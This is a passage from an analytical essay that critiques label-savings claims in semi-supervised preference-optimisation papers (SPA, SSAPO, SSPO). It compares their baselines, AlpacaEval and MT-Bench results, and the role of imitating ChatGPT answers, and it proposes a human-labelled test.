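The rerun also stopped after two rounds, but that probably matters little, since the original Mistral run had its best length-controlled score after its second round.

Of these changes, the stronger starting model has the best support. Kim and colleagues used 2,000 labels on two models that were already well tuned, and SPA's lead over DPO was 0.9 points on Llama-3 and 1.1 on Phi-3. Chu and colleagues list a lead of 1.2 points on Llama-3. With the rerun, there are five comparisons on instruction-tuned models, and SPA leads by about one point in each. Each lead is too small to mean much alone, but their agreement suggests that SPA helps such models slightly.

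A one-point lead can still produce a large multiplier for label savings. On Mistral, SPA scored 18.2% with 611 labels, and DPO scored 18.0% with 6,113. The multiplier is therefore above ten, but it comes from the flat part of DPO's curve, where more labels barely raise the score, and few users would notice the difference between the two models.

### How little the baselines trained

The DPO baseline with 611 labels may hardly differ from the untrained model. Lee and colleagues trained it for one pass in batches of 64, or about ten updates, at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. An optimiser such as AdamW moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so each added parameter could have moved by no more than about 0.000005. SSPO training on Mistral used about 670 updates and a learning rate 20 times as high.

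This wasn't necessarily careless, since the team tried learning rates from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-4}$ for each method and reports the best. Larger steps apparently didn't help DPO. In that case, the 17.0% mostly reflects the starting model, and the comparison is weak evidence of how much a model can learn from 611 labels. The untrained model's score would show whether this is right, but the main results don't include it.

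The small updates also give a rough idea of the noise. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, was trained on the same 611 pairs for the same number of updates and with a similarly low learning rate. If neither method changed the model much, the two should score about the same. On Mistral, DPO scored 17.0% and SimPO 13.2%, while on Llama-3, DPO scored 12.1% and SimPO 14.3%. Differences of two to four points may therefore reflect chance or some detail of the evaluation, which makes SPA's lead of just over one point in the rerun even less certain.

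Scores from different papers are less comparable still. All three groups tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Kim and colleagues | Chu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.40% | – | – |
| DPO on the seed | 24.17% | 20.61% | 12.1% |
| SPA | 25.03% | 21.85% | 13.4% |
| SSAPO | – | 33.33% | – |
| SSPO | – | – | 14.8% |

The smaller number of gold labels in the last column can't explain why its scores are so far below the untrained model's 21.40% in the first column. Even SSPO with 6,113 labels reaches only 20.7%. Ten tiny updates are unlikely to have damaged the model that much, so the groups probably generated or judged the answers differently. The scores are therefore informative only for comparing methods within the same paper.

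### SSAPO's higher score

SSAPO's lead over SPA on Mistral depends on this kind of comparison. Chu and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from the SPA paper instead of rerunning the methods. But their setup scored about five points higher than the equivalent version of SPA even with SSAPO's worst-case step switched off.

The reported scores for Mistral vary widely between experiments. On MT-Bench, SSAPO scores 6.68, lower than the 6.81 from DPO trained on the seed labels alone.

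They also compare their 7-billion-parameter SSAPO model with Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters. The smaller model has a length-controlled win rate of 24.44%, compared with 21.4% for Mistral-Large. The smaller model is unlikely to be better across a broad range of tasks. More likely, training taught it to give the kind of answer this benchmark's judge prefers without making it more capable in other respects.

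Every SSAPO run used 2,000 seed labels, so these results can't establish a label multiplier. At most, they can show a gain over baselines that use the same number of labels, and only if the baselines use the same training code and evaluation as SSAPO.

### Does 1% beat 10%?

On Mistral, SSPO scored 26.7% with 611 labels, far above every baseline trained on ten times as many. The best of those baselines, SPA, scored 19.1%, and the gap is too large to dismiss as noise. This advantage does not hold on Llama-3, where SSPO scored 14.8% with 611 labels, while SSRM scored 15.1% and KTO scored 16.7% with 6,113 labels each.

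The methods in the Mistral comparison were also trained on different amounts of data. SSPO used 20,786 UltraChat answers that the DPO baseline did not. ChatGPT wrote those answers, so this is partly distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Replacing 5,500 GPT-4 labels with 20,000 ChatGPT answers reduces the number of labels, but the method still relies heavily on OpenAI's models.

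Lee and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in an appendix. They gave two baselines the same UltraChat answers and trained them to imitate every one, without deciding which were good:

| Method on Mistral | 611 labels | 6,113 labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO plus imitation | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SimPO plus imitation | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

When SSPO and the baselines have the same answers available, SSPO with 611 labels (1%) no longer beats the baselines with 6,113 (10%), and both baselines score higher. On a log-scale interpolation between the two label counts, DPO plus imitation needs about 710 labels to reach SSPO's 26.7%, a multiplier of 1.2, and SimPO plus imitation needs about 3,300, a multiplier of 5.3. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so both multipliers are very uncertain, but the 1.2 against the stronger baseline gives little reason to expect a large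 saving.

The pseudo-labels may still help a little. SSPO was ahead in all four comparisons, and it beat SimPO plus imitation, which uses the same kind of reward, by 1.6 and 2.7 points. But the team tuned how fast SSPO shifted its weight from the seed to the UltraChat answers, while the imitation baselines gave those answers a fixed weight of 1. Tuning the baselines in the same way might close or reverse the gap.

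Imitating ChatGPT may not fully explain SSPO's gain. SSPO assumes that a certain share of the UltraChat answers are good and weights its labels accordingly. When the team set this share to 10%, bad labels got nine times the weight of good ones, so training mostly pushed the model away from ChatGPT's answers. SSPO still scored 25.6% with 6,113 gold labels, well above DPO's 18.0%. Imitation can't explain that gap, but more and larger updates might.

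Training the starting model to imitate the UltraChat answers, without any gold labels, would help to separate these explanations. If it also scored about 26%, the 611 labels would have contributed almost nothing. The result would also clear up whether the starting model had already been tuned on UltraChat, since imitating the answers a second time would presumably add less than seeing them for the first time. Lee and colleagues describe their starting models as already tuned on UltraChat, but the Mistral and Llama-3 models they name are general instruction-tuned releases, and Kim and colleagues wrote that they knew of no Llama-3 model tuned on UltraChat.

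The examples in the paper fit the imitation account. One test question asks how to sew a button on a shirt. The SSPO model lists supplies and numbered steps, much like an UltraChat answer to nearly the same question, while the KTO model answers in two sentences. Lee and colleagues found this example by searching for test questions with close counterparts in UltraChat but not in UltraFeedback, and they report numerous matches. They take this as evidence that the method finds hidden preferences in the unpaired answers, but a model that simply copied the format would give the same kind of answer, so the imitation baselines would be the natural comparison for these examples.

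One clear practical advantage of SSPO is that it doesn't need to generate new answers. Two passes on Mistral took about 11 GPU hours, compared with 56 to 67 for two rounds of SPA at the speed Kim and colleagues report. For someone who already has thousands of good answers, DPO plus imitation is the obvious first choice, and SSPO is the next step if that isn't enough.

### What AlpacaEval and MT-Bench can measure

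Results on the two benchmarks often differ for these methods. In the comparison on Mistral, SSPO beat DPO by 9.7 points on AlpacaEval, but on MT-Bench it scored 7.7 to DPO's 7.6. Every method in that comparison except SSRM scored between 7.5 and 7.8 on MT-Bench, whether it used 1% or 10% of the labels. With scores this close, MT-Bench can't distinguish the two amounts, so it can't show that 1% is as good as 10%.

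AlpacaEval separates the models better, but only as judged by GPT-4. Its length adjustment removes length bias, but it can't remove a preference for headings, lists or a confident tone unless these vary with length. Both benchmarks also cover general conversation, so they are poor tests for preferences that differ from GPT-4's or for subjects in which GPT-4 makes mistakes.

In the SSPO paper, Lee and colleagues trained models on 1,093 medical and 125 business preference pairs but scored them on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which are general benchmarks. The results therefore mostly show whether specialist training made general answers better or worse, although the paper describes them as evidence for alignment with expert knowledge. On the Mistral-based medical model with 1,093 labels, plain DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate of all the methods, at 8.7%. A test of medical preferences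 would need medical questions and judges who can recognise a wrong answer.

### The best case for the savings

A good defense of using GPT-4's labels is that the training procedure treats a label the same way whoever gave it, so GPT-4 can stand in for any costly annotator. Using it also makes large experiments affordable and provides a baseline with the full set of gold labels, which few teams could buy from people. Even if the result applied only to labels from strong models, it would be useful to anyone who has to pay for many calls to one or whose data must stay in-house.

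SPA also achieved a higher length-controlled rate than DPO on all four models Kim and colleagues tried, and with all three seed sets on Mistral. The second group found smaller gains on Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3. Longer answers can't easily explain these gains, since the measure adjusts for length.

This reply is convincing that self-annotation can help, but less convincing about how many labels it saves. A gain of one point on an instruction-tuned model is useful if computing is cheap, but it doesn't justify cutting a label budget by 97%. Some preferences are easier for the starting model to learn than others, even though the procedure may treat all labels alike. GPT-4's general preferences are probably among the easiest, given how much of these models' training data came from OpenAI's systems.

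There is less evidence from real human labels, and it points to smaller savings. Afzali and colleagues report that weighted labels from a small model, trained on 20% of HH-RLHF's human labels, beat full human annotation. However, that 20% is 34,000 labels, and they used a reward model to score the results of single runs. RLTHF's figure of 6–7% comes from simulated annotators. Galatolo and Beloucif's activation probe, trained on 500 human labels, had a multiplier of two to five for most of their models, though a language model judged the results. Two to five is a more sensible planning figure than 30 or 100, at least for a preference that resembles theirs.

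A team could test SPA's claim directly, at modest cost, by choosing a preference that GPT-4 is unlikely to share, such as a newspaper's house style, and having the newspaper's editors label 6,000 pairs. The team would train one model with SPA, starting from 2,000 of those labels, and another with plain DPO on all 6,000. The editors would then compare the two models' answers to 620 new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. At 67 cents a judgment, the labels and comparisons would cost about $4,400, though editors may well charge more. If SPA's answers won at least 45% of the comparisons, self-annotation would have replaced roughly 4,000 human labels, by the editors' own standards.
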